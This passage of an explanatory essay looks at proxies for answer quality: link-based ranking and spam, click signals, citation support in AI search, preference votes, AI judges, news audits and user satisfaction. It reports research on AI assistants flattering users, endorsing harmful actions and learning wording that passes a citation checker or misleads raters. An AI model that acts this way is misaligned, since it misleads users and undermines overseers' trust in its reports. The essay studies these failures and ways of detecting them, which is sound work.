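$$PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85\left(\frac{PR(A)}{2} + PR(B)\right)$$

A computer can solve them by starting each page at one third and applying the formula repeatedly. The first round gives 0.33 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.48 for C, and the scores settle at 0.39, 0.21 and 0.40. C scores highest because two pages link to it. A has only one incoming link but scores almost as high, because that link comes from C, which links to no other page.

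Links were some evidence of quality on the early web because adding one took a little effort and usually earned nothing, so people mostly linked to pages they had found worth reading. *Inside PageRank* (Bianchini, Gori and Scarselli, 2005) describes PageRank as relying on the "democratic nature of the Web". Even then, links did not measure truth. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (Brin and Page, 1998) presents PageRank as a measure of the human interest and attention that a page receives. A hoax can attract plenty of both, and a link someone adds to mock it counts as much as one added to recommend it.

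Once a high rank brought in money, site owners had a reason to create links themselves. For example, the owner of B could remove the link to C and set up a new page D, so that B and D link only to each other.

| Page | PageRank before | PageRank after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| D | – | 0.39 |

B moves from last place to first although nobody has improved its content. The random surfer who reaches B now goes back and forth between B and D until a random jump leads elsewhere. A single new page has much less effect on a web of billions of pages, so spammers worked on a larger scale. They built networks of sites that linked to one another, bought links from other site owners and posted links in blog comments. As these links multiplied, a link became weaker evidence that anyone had found the page worth reading, which is the adversarial variant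 of Goodhart's law.

Search companies responded by discounting links. In 2005 the largest companies adopted a tag called nofollow, which site owners could add to a link so that it wouldn't count towards ranking. The tag made comment spam less rewarding, but it also removed some good evidence. After Wikipedia applied it to all outgoing links in 2007, references its editors had chosen with care no longer counted either. In 2012 Google began to demote sites that appeared to have manufactured their links. This kept links useful as one signal among many, but the contest with spammers continued.

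### What clicks repaired and what they made worse

Google also learned from the people who searched. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. He reasoned in part that a search engine with more users can learn more from them. The opinion describes Navboost, a ranking system that stores which results people clicked for each query. Google trains it on 13 months of data, which Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. A later court document, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, repeats the finding that user data directly improves quality at every stage of search. Its examples of such data are which link someone clicks, how long they hover over it, and whether and how quickly they come back from the page.

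Clicks made up for several weaknesses of links. A network of sites that link to one another can't by itself make searchers choose its pages, and searchers who do land on a useless page tend to go straight back to the results. Clicks also relate to a particular query, which helps with ambiguous ones such as "Mahjong", whereas PageRank gives a page the same score for every query. Clicks arrive sooner too, because other sites may take months to link to a good new page, while searchers can start choosing it on its first day. The court was deciding a competition case and had no reason to ask whether the pages people chose were true, but its finding that clicks improve search is good evidence that they fixed real problems with links and were not simply a worse measure.

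Clicks are a worse stand-in for accuracy than links, because a person who links to a page has usually read it, while a person who clicks on a search result has usually seen only its title and a line or two of text. Clicks therefore reward pages for looking promising. Search engines try to correct for this by measuring how quickly people return to the results, but this measure is hard to interpret. Someone who returns after ten seconds may have found nothing useful or may have found the one date they needed, and someone who stays for ten minutes may be reading a careful explanation or an absorbing conspiracy theory.

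Clicks also depend on the ranking they are supposed to improve. Suppose 90% of searchers look at the first result and 20% look at the fifth (all figures here are invented). If 30% of those who look at the first result click on it, it gets 27 clicks per 100 searches. If 60% of those who look at the fifth result click on it, it gets only 12. A search engine that used raw clicks would keep the first result on top, even though people who see the fifth are twice as likely to click on it. Engineers can correct for this by dividing each result's clicks by the share of searchers who looked at it, which gives 30 and 60. The corrected figure is a better measure of what searchers want to open, but not of accuracy. If most people who search for a home remedy already believe that it works, a page saying that it works may still rank first after a perfect correction. Ranking by clicks can also make results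 less accurate where links had favoured the better page, for instance when doctors link to a dry page of guidance and searchers prefer a livelier one with factual errors.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much this happened at Google, because the company combines clicks with links, the text of the page, human quality ratings and many other signals. Other measures of use can also influence a search company. In 2019, for example, people inside Google disagreed about whether to aim for more queries.

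### Citation support in early AI search

An AI assistant with web search retrieves pages, writes an answer from them and attaches links to its sentences. The links make the answer easier to check, provided the linked pages support the sentences. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of this support. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's statements about the world whose citations fully support them. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

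Both measures are necessary because either is easy to raise alone. As Liu and colleagues point out, an assistant that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. An assistant that wrote ten sentences and gave a correct citation for only one of them would have 100% precision but 10% recall.

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The queries included past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. The researchers paid 34 people to read the answers and the cited pages, and to rate how helpful and informative each answer was from 1 to 5. On average, only 51.5% of the sentences in the answers were fully supported by citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

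| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The raters found YouChat the most helpful even though its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine. Across the four systems, citation precision and perceived utility had a correlation of −0.96. This is a nearly perfect inverse relationship, but with only four data points, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to roughly zero. The systems also differed in many other ways, and their ratings spanned less than a third of a point. The result therefore doesn't establish that users in general prefer badly cited answers.

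Liu and colleagues propose an explanation that makes the correlation less alarming. Bing Chat's sentences were much closer to the wording of the cited pages than those of the other systems. A page almost always supports text copied from it, but that text may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were correct but its answer was of little use. On this account, raters marked answers down because they were irrelevant, not because they were well sourced. A team that optimised for citation precision alone could therefore end up with an assistant that copies accurately but doesn't help. All four systems date from early 2023, so the figures are out of date, but the same risk exists today.

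### Whether people prefer more citations

If an assistant learns from users' choices, it matters how citations affect those choices. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected users' choices on a public website between March and May 2025. Visitors typed a question, saw answers from two anonymous assistants with web search and voted for the one they preferred. The site gathered 12,652 votes on 13 models.

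Miroyan and colleagues analysed the votes with the same kind of formula that reward models use, adding a term for how the two answers differ in some feature:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r_a - r_b + \beta x\big)$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the general strengths of the two models, and $x$ is the difference in the feature on a normalised scale. The estimated coefficient for the number of citations was $\beta = 0.209$. Between equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead on citations therefore has a 55% chance of winning instead of 50%. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, so the same lead in length gives a 58% chance.

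They then checked whether the quality of the citations affected the votes. For about 800 conversations, a language model split each answer into claims, read the page cited for each claim and labelled the page as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting the claim. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, corresponding to winning chances of 57.1% and 56.8%. Voters therefore appear to have rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

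If these associations are causal, an assistant trained on such votes could gain almost as much from adding an irrelevant link as from adding a good one, and irrelevant links are easier to find. Training on satisfaction would then increase the number of citations without making them more likely to support the claims they accompany, so people who look to links for reassurance would feel more reassured without having more evidence.

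Miroyan and colleagues describe the analysis as purely correlational, however, and there are other reasons for caution. Some citations labelled irrelevant were near misses, such as a page on a related topic or a claim that went slightly beyond its source, and a voter could miss this even after opening the link. Errors by the labelling model would also bring the two coefficients closer together, because some supporting citations would be counted as irrelevant and some irrelevant ones as supporting. The number of citations may also partly reflect how thoroughly an assistant searched. One model, sonar-pro, won 63.9% of its comparisons when it took in a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount. Its users may have liked the better research rather than the additional links.

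The sources voters favoured don't suggest that they were choosing mainly for reliability. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media did somewhat better, while those that cited Wikipedia did somewhat worse. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for current events. In one example, a voter with a question about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages, which were more up to date. That was a sensible choice, so voters may still care about accuracy when they reject an answer that cites a generally reliable source.

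*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) later found the opposite preference about the number of citations. It analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers chose between AI answers to scientific questions and had access to the cited sources. With the answers' length and the uniqueness of their content held constant, a lead in number of citations that was one standard deviation larger was associated with a 3.5 percentage point lower chance of winning. For diversity of citations, a lead larger by one standard deviation was associated with a 1.8 point higher chance. In a second collection, with only 169 comparisons by 31 annotators who had or were working towards doctorates, the effects went in the same directions and were larger, at −6.5 and +11.7 points.

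Diversity here has a precise meaning. If a share $p_i$ of an answer's citations goes to source $i$, its diversity is

$$C_D = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

An answer that cites one article eight times has a diversity of 0. An answer that cites four articles has a diversity of 2, whether it cites each article once or each article twice. Having fewer citations with the same diversity therefore mostly means repeating articles less often. The researchers' preference for fewer citations may largely be a dislike of repetition.

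This may explain part of the disagreement with Search Arena, where answers with more citations could also have drawn on more sources. In the smaller of the two scientific collections, an answer with a one-standard-deviation lead in both the number and diversity of its citations would come out about 5 points ahead. In SciArena, such an answer would still come out nearly 2 points behind, so repetition can't explain all of the disagreement.

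Access to the sources is another possible explanation. Researchers who can open a cited article can notice when it doesn't support a claim, and more citations give them more chances to notice. They also know their field, so they may need less reassurance from links. But Hou and colleagues didn't vary access among judges to test its effect, and judges with access may not have opened the sources. The questions also differed, since SciArena's were all scientific, while visitors to Search Arena also asked for recommendations, advice and creative writing. And in SciArena, both assistants worked from the same retrieved documents, so an additional citation couldn't be a sign of a more thorough search, whereas it could be in Miroyan and colleagues' data.

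Both analyses are observational, so they don't establish the cause. An experiment could settle much of the question by showing people identical answers with randomly chosen sets of citations, and giving only some participants the relevant passages from the sources. So far, the evidence fits the view that people reward the mere presence of citations when checking is inconvenient and become more selective when it is easy. A company that accepts this view could pay experts to make some of its comparisons and show them the cited passages, which would make the resulting reward model less likely to favour answers padded with citations.

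### AI judges and false references

Companies increasingly use language models to make such comparisons because they are cheaper than people. Hou and colleagues tested four of these judges, none of which could open the sources. All four preferred diverse citations in SciArena, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, a stronger preference than the researchers showed. Their results differed on the number of citations. One judge, trained specifically to compare answers, gave answers with more citations a 12.8-point penalty, while two of the others showed no significant preference.

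Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference lists of some answers without changing the text. Scrambling the words of the titles or putting in wrong years made all four judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose the damaged answer. Swapping the web addresses between references had a much smaller effect, of 2 to 4 points, which was significant for only two judges. Yet a link to the wrong article would probably hurt a reader checking a claim more than a wrong year would. The judges couldn't follow links, so it isn't surprising that they reacted most to damage visible in the text of the reference. Training an assistant on their verdicts would reward references that look right more than links that lead to the right article.

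Human judges did better at penalizing mismatches between citations and reference lists. In the smaller collection, some answers cited sources missing from the reference list or listed sources the text never cited. These mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points with human judges, but the AI judges showed no comparable penalty.

### Audits of AI answers about the news

Audits examine the answers users get rather than the preferences that training may reward. The largest recent audit of sourcing in AI assistants' news answers comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. The German broadcaster DW, one of 22 participating organisations,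 lists the assistants as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that the journalists tested the free versions in 14 languages and 18 countries.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%. At least 11% of all answers must therefore have had a serious sourcing problem without a major accuracy problem. For example, an answer can report the news correctly but credit it to the wrong outlet. The EBU and BBC list several kinds of sourcing failure in a companion toolkit, including invented links, wrong claims about whether a source is available, and articles credited to an outlet that had only republished them.

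Sourcing quality varied widely between products. The EBU and BBC report found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, but in fewer than 25% of answers from each of the other three assistants. If all four contributed equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. All four companies presumably face similar pressure to please users, so the gap suggests that engineering matters a great deal and that poor sourcing in 2025 was not just a consequence of building a popular assistant.

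The audit covers only news, and it can't show why the errors happened. A wrong link may come from a retrieval failure, from training on preferences or from an assistant's limited ability. The auditors also have an interest in the outcome, because assistants use their journalism and may draw away their audience. When the EBU released the results, it pressed regulators to enforce existing laws (EBU, 2025). Independent replications would therefore be useful, but the auditors' interest is hardly a reason to dismiss thousands of judgements by journalists. The EBU also said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. This would be valuable because assistants change within months, and repeated audits using the same method could show whether sourcing improves while ratings and return visits rise.

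### Pages written for an AI reader

An assistant's answer can match the page it cites and still be wrong, because the page itself may be wrong. People who write web pages also have their own reasons to want assistants to cite them. Rewriting pages for this purpose is called *generative engine optimisation*, and it is the successor to link spam, although much of it is harmless editing. The CHASE study by Gao and colleagues reviews earlier work which found that adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page can substantially change how visible it is in AI answers. A page's references used to suggest that its author had done some research, but writers may now add them to make the page more visible.

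In the CHASE simulation, repeatedly rewriting documents to match the features of highly ranked ones weakened the link between those features and quality. In a separate test, the ranking model also wrote answers and cited documents for them. A randomly chosen cited document ranked higher than a randomly chosen uncited one about 85% of the time. Authors who write for the ranking are therefore, to a large extent, also writing for citation.

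The rewriting mostly preserved the facts. Another language model checked 3,472 rewritten documents and found no problem in 93%. It found that rewriting had added invented content to 3.4% and removed citations from 2.3%. A document that never reached the top tenth would be rewritten five or six times over the 20 rounds. If each rewrite carried an independent 3.4% risk of invention, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. The share of rewrites with problems didn't grow over time, so the simulation doesn't show a collapse in the reliability of sources. However, real authors may be less scrupulous than a model instructed to keep to the facts.

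In some subject areas, lower ranks were associated with a group of features that signal evidence, including citations, quotations and named sources. Gao and colleagues warn that this association does not prove a penalty. If the link were causal, authors would benefit from removing the details that let readers check a page.

### What automatic checking can correct

Checking citation support costs less than checking accuracy, even by hand. Liu and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes per answer and earned a dollar for each answer with citations. At that rate, the comparison of two assistants in the first section would take about 470 hours instead of 1,750 and cost $7,000. A language model can do the work faster still, along the lines of the labelling in Search Arena:

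1. Split the answer into separate claims and pair each claim with its citation.
2. Download the cited page.
3. Have a model judge whether the page supports the claim, is irrelevant to it or contradicts it.

The developer can then remove the citations that fail, have the assistant revise the claims, or count only supporting citations in the reward. This corrects the weakness that Search Arena suggests, where an irrelevant link counts about as much as a good one. If 74.5% of citations are good, as in Liu and colleagues' audit, a checker might catch 90% of the bad ones and wrongly reject 10% of the good ones (these error rates are invented). Of 1,000 citations, it would let through about 670 good ones and 26 bad ones, raising precision to 96%. It would also reject about 75 good citations, so the assistant would have to find replacements or leave those claims without a source.

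Checking citations is still difficult because many pages block automatic downloads and calls to a language model cost money. For these reasons, Miroyan and colleagues checked only about 800 of the 24,000 conversations. Even if prices fall, a checker can't compare a claim with a page it can't open. A checker that looks only at existing citations also misses claims that have none, so an assistant could improve its score by citing less. The developer therefore has to track recall as well.

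The harder problem begins when passing the checker becomes the goal. Suppose an unsupported claim has a 10% chance of getting past the checker, and the assistant may reword it until it passes. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. Real attempts are not independent, since a checker that rejects a claim will often reject a paraphrase too. But training can find wording that the checker tends to accept, just as Gao, Schulman and Hilton's assistants found answers that a reward model overrated. A developer can detect this by keeping a second checker out of training and having people review a sample of the citations that pass. If the first checker's pass rate rises and the human reviewers' doesn't, the assistant has learned to satisfy the checker.

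No checker of this type compares the cited page with the world. Liu and colleagues are clear that verifiability isn't factuality, and that users may not bother to open the sources. The effect on accuracy depends on three shares. Let $s$ be the share of claims with a supporting citation, $t$ the share of those claims that are true, and $u$ the share of the remaining claims that are true. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,t + (1-s)\,u.$$

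With $s = 0.75$, $t = 0.9$ and $u = 0.7$ (invented figures), 85% of the claims are true. If a checker raises $s$ to 0.95 and nothing else changes, accuracy rises to 89%. But an assistant that has to find support for more claims may turn to simply worded pages that are easy to quote, and these may be less reliable. If $t$ falls to 0.85 as a result, accuracy drops to about 84%, slightly lower than before the checker, even though sources now support 95% of the claims. A developer can guard against this by limiting which sources count, for example to official guidance on medical questions. But someone then has to judge the sources, which brings back some of the expert work that counting citations was meant to avoid.

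## Satisfaction: what users can and cannot judge

A company that doesn't want to pay experts to judge its answers can ask its users instead. Users have already read the answers, give their opinions for free, and know better than anyone what they were trying to find out. But a thumbs-up alone could mean several things.

### What a rating reports

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether the landlord may keep part of the deposit to repaint the flat. The assistant replies, clearly and sympathetically, that the landlord may not, and the tenant gives it a thumbs-up. The tenant may have found the answer useful, easy to follow or kind, been glad that it took their side, or believed that it was correct. The tenant can judge most of these things well, and knows at least as well as any expert whether the explanation was clear to them. But they asked because they didn't know the law, so they can report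 only a belief about whether the answer was correct.

Whether users believe an answer can also depend on things that aren't in it. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 801 people read AI-generated replies about a personal dispute, and the researchers told some of them that another person had written theirs. Being told this raised the quality rating of the same replies by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. The Search Arena voters who seemed to reward irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones may likewise have been responding to how reliable an answer looked.

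Users can judge some answers, though. Someone who has forgotten the title of a film usually recognises it at once, and a programmer can run the code an assistant has written. People also ask about subjects they already know something about, and a nurse with a medical question will catch mistakes that most patients would miss. How well a rating reflects accuracy therefore depends on the question and on who is asking.

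### Answers as credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a *search good*, such as a shirt chosen for its colour, before they pay, and an *experience good*, such as a restaurant meal, afterwards. They can't judge the quality of a *credence good* at reasonable cost even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added this category in 1973, and car repair is a standard example. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car then runs well, the owner doesn't know whether the old part would have lasted another five years.

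A single answer can have all three kinds of quality. The tenant sees immediately whether the reply is readable. If it includes a draft letter to the landlord, the tenant learns within days whether the landlord responds. But if the landlord gives in, the tenant may never learn whether the law required it or the landlord just wanted to avoid an argument. Similarly, the influenza patient who took antibiotics and recovered may never learn whether the drugs helped. Code and recipes are mostly experience goods, while medical, legal and historical answers are often credence goods for the people who most need them.

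Markets for credence goods can reward unnecessary work even when sellers are honest, although the usual worry is that dishonest sellers will exploit buyers' ignorance. Suppose every mechanic in a town is sincere, but some are overcautious and replace parts too early. Their customers' cars would never break down, so the customers would recommend them warmly. After some years, the overcautious mechanics would have most of the business. Selecting assistants by user ratings can work in the same way.

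Buyers of credence goods protect themselves by getting second opinions, using licensed professionals, or paying an inspector who doesn't sell repairs. A user can get a second opinion from another assistant in seconds, which is faster than driving to another garage. The second opinion is less useful if both companies trained their assistants on similar ratings, because the assistants may make the same mistake.

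### When a pleasing falsehood pays

A small calculation shows how often users must notice falsehoods for ratings to discourage them. Compare an honest answer with a false one that users would rather hear. If a user doesn't notice the falsehood, it gains $g$ points over the honest answer. If the user notices, it loses $c$ points. Let $d$ be the detection rate, meaning the share of users who notice before they rate. The expected advantage of the falsehood is

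$$(1-d)\,g - d\,c,$$

which is positive whenever

$$d < \frac{g}{g+c}.$$

With $g=1$ and $c=4$, users who notice a flattering falsehood penalize it four times as heavily as the others reward it, yet it still gains on average if fewer than 20% of users notice. If 10% notice, it gains half a point on average, and if 30% notice, it loses half a point.

A harsher penalty lowers the threshold, but slowly. When 5% of users notice, the penalty has to be 19 times the gain for honesty to be the better strategy. A thumbs-down can't be that large a penalty, because it counts as one person's displeasure however serious the mistake was.

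Adding knowledgeable raters helps more. Suppose experts notice 90% of falsehoods on a topic and everyone else notices 5%. If 10% of the raters are experts, the group notices 13.5% of falsehoods on average, and a falsehood still gains more in ratings than it loses. That changes once experts make up about 18% of the raters. A company could reach that share by hiring some experts or by giving their ratings extra weight, which would be much cheaper than having experts check everything.

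However, the average detection rate can look safe even when users miss most falsehoods on some questions. Suppose users notice 55% of falsehoods on half of all questions and 5% on the other half. At the overall rate of 30%, an assistant that flattered everyone about everything would lose points. But one that flattered only on the questions users can't check would gain 0.75 points on each. Training on ratings rewards individual answers, so it can push an assistant towards this selective flattery, and a model may even learn to mislead its raters. Companies that track detection rates should therefore do so by topic.

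### Ratings and factual accuracy

People often fail to catch AI mistakes even when they have the means to. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* describes an experiment with 1,372 participants and over 9,500 trials. When the AI's reasoning was faulty, participants accepted it 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. The second figure is close to the 20% threshold only by coincidence, since the values of $g$ and $c$ above are invented. It also doesn't exactly measure how often people notice mistakes, because someone may suspect a mistake and go along with it anyway, or may reject the AI's answer out of habit. Still, the figure suggests that low detection rates are realistic.

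Bad advice can also make people more sure of themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the advice almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were correct about a third as often as participants without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. A satisfaction survey taken right after they answered would have recorded that confidence. Because of how the questions were chosen, these figures don't measure how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use. Participants followed the advice less and answered more accurately when they were paid for correct answers and penalised for wrong ones, so people can detect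 more errors when they have a reason to take care.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provides the classic evidence on whether the comparisons used in training favour falsehoods. *Sycophancy* means an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth. The paper described each pair of answers in Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons by 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. The model was right on 71.3% of comparisons it hadn't seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters managed about 72% on the same data, so the 23 features captured most of what could be predicted. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs.

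Lee's Korean article on why people choose agreeable AI, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), reports two further results from the 2023 paper. Human raters and reward models sometimes chose a persuasively written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimising answers for a reward model sometimes made them less truthful. These results are more direct evidence about accuracy than whether an answer matches a user's beliefs, because those beliefs may be correct.

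*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the same Anthropic comparisons and two other collections, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were still somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the difference varied between collections, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. When the user is right, preferring the answer that agrees also means preferring the accurate one. The pressure towards flattery therefore seems to depend on the subject, how open the user is to correction and the instructions raters received.

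Models may also learn flattery from the example answers they first imitate, before anyone compares two answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) identified a pattern in models' internal activity that goes with sycophancy and measured how strongly different training texts matched it. By this measure, the example answers were about as sycophantic as the texts used for preference training, except for OLMo 3, whose preference texts scored higher. This doesn't show how much each stage of training changes the model, but a company that corrected its ratings but not its example answers might still end up with a sycophantic model.

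Ratings can also harm accuracy indirectly, by favouring a style that brings mistakes with it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether warmth is such a style in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of a study that *Nature* published in 2026. They rewrote the assistants' replies in 3,667 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content, then trained five models on them, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They then asked the original and the warm models questions with checkable answers, including medical exam questions and questions about common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

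The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, and on the medical questions it was 8.6. The increase was 11 points when users added a false belief to their question, such as that London is the capital of France. When users said they were sad, the increase was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 for the same questions without any personal remark.

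Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these models did between 3 points worse and 13 points better than the originals, so additional training was not harmful in itself. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after correcting for length. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A company that reran only such tests before a release would probably have missed the problem.

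However, nobody rated the warm answers for satisfaction, so the study shows that warmth can reduce accuracy but not whether selecting on ratings would produce warmth. The University of Oxford (2026), in its account of the published study, says that commercial pressure to build engaging AI remains, even though some companies have withdrawn changes that made their assistants more agreeable. One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, with 804 participants, gives a reason to doubt that ratings would favour warmth. It varied a reply's tone separately from its verdict. A warmer, more human tone had no significant overall effect on ratings of quality, on trust or on willingness to return, whereas siding with the user raised all three. The experiment concerned personal disputes, and people may value warmth more when they discuss an illness, but it suggests that a team selecting on ratings would gain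 more from agreement than from a friendly manner.

Users can still keep in mind Ibrahim's caution, in PsyPost's report on the study, that the answer that feels warmer isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Ratings and personal advice

Personal advice is harder to assess because often no fact settles whether it was right, so Cheng and colleagues used human opinion as the standard. They gave 11 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, three collections of text: ordinary requests for advice, statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all the selected posts, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions. Across all three collections, they affirmed users 49% more often than people did.

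In one of the Reddit cases, described in KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), someone had left litter hanging in a tree in a park that had no bins. The forum thought this was clearly wrong because visitors should take their litter home. A model replied that leaving it there was perfectly reasonable and that the person had done their best. Reddit's voters are no authority on ethics and may be stricter than most people, but Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used the judgement of paid online workers instead.

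The researchers ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to find out what such validation does to people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable. The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing replies on seven-point scales.

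| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

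People who read the endorsing reply were surer of themselves and less ready to make amends. They also rated the reply more highly, trusted its source more and were more willing to use it again. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew more about what had happened than any reply could tell them. The replies also affected behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

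Many participants called the endorsing chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that such descriptions were about as common for the endorsing chatbot as for the critical one. Participants therefore showed no sign of recognising that the endorsing chatbot was designed to take their side, so the detection rate for flattery in the calculation above was low. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, flattery influenced people more if they thought the adviser was more objective.

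Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison: no group received a neutral reply. The critical chatbot had instructions to find fault whatever the user told it. In the live chats, participants recalled ambiguous conflicts and nobody established who was to blame, so the critical chatbot was no better informed than the flattering one. Some of the preference for endorsement may therefore be a reasonable dislike of unfounded criticism. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval, which made them a poor baseline.

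According to Lee, 438 participants in another 2026 experiment, by Braydon Hall and William Hart, each chose a relationship problem that was bothering them and discussed it with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its default settings. People who talked to the affirming chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the affirming one on enjoyment and on how hard people thought.

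This answers part of the objection to Cheng and colleagues' design, because the default chatbot wasn't instructed to flatter anyone. It also shows that satisfaction with the same conversation depends on what users are asked. A company would have kept the affirming version if it asked users whether they enjoyed the chat, but the challenging one if it asked what they had learned. But users' sense that they learned something is also only a belief. Hall and Hart didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision, and each participant had only one conversation on one subject.

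Lee also cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. Of these, 44% had used it for mental health or counselling, and nearly 18% of that group (about 80 people) said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey doesn't show that the advice was flattering or that the decisions were bad.

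The experiments on personal advice provide stronger evidence for the claim that people reward validation than for any claim about factual accuracy, since telling someone they were right to leave a party early isn't necessarily false. For factual questions, the evidence that ratings favour agreement over truth is thinner and comes mostly from older comparisons, and newer analyses have narrowed that finding.

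### In defence of satisfaction

Satisfaction also has advantages as a measure, and a company that ignored it would build a worse product, because users know things that no expert grader does. An expert can confirm that an explanation of compound interest is correct, but only the person who asked can say whether it answered the question they had in mind, whether they already knew the first half and whether they now understand it. Baidu's engineers found the same advantage when they used users' behaviour to judge search sessions better than human annotators could.

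Many questions also have no single right answer. When someone asks for a name for their dog or a way to begin a wedding speech, the goal is mostly to find something they like, so their own opinion is a better measure than an expert's. Even on personal matters, agreement is often appropriate. Lee points out that someone who wants sympathy after an awful day doesn't need a chatbot to argue with them. A chatbot that objected to everything would be as useless as one that agreed with everything.

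The most serious objection is that adults are entitled to decide what they want from a service. If a company thinks something people like is bad for them and trains its assistant to give them less of it, the company replaces their judgement with its own. This is paternalistic, and the company's judgement isn't obviously better. On questions of politics, family or religion, its experts may present their own values as expertise. A grader who marks an answer down for being "too validating" may simply disapprove of how the user lives.

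This objection is strong where users know what they are getting, as when a runner asks for encouragement before a race and receives it. It is much weaker for the tenant, who liked the answer because they thought it stated the law correctly. If the landlord was entitled to the money, the tenant's approval rested on a mistake. Correcting that mistake doesn't override the tenant's wishes, because the tenant wanted to know the law.

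Users make an immediate judgement when they read an answer. Their considered judgement is the one they would make after learning the relevant facts and seeing what followed. A company that aims at considered judgement can still get it wrong, but it is trying to find out what users would think instead of deciding what they should think. When the two judgements agree, as with the dog's name, the immediate rating is enough.

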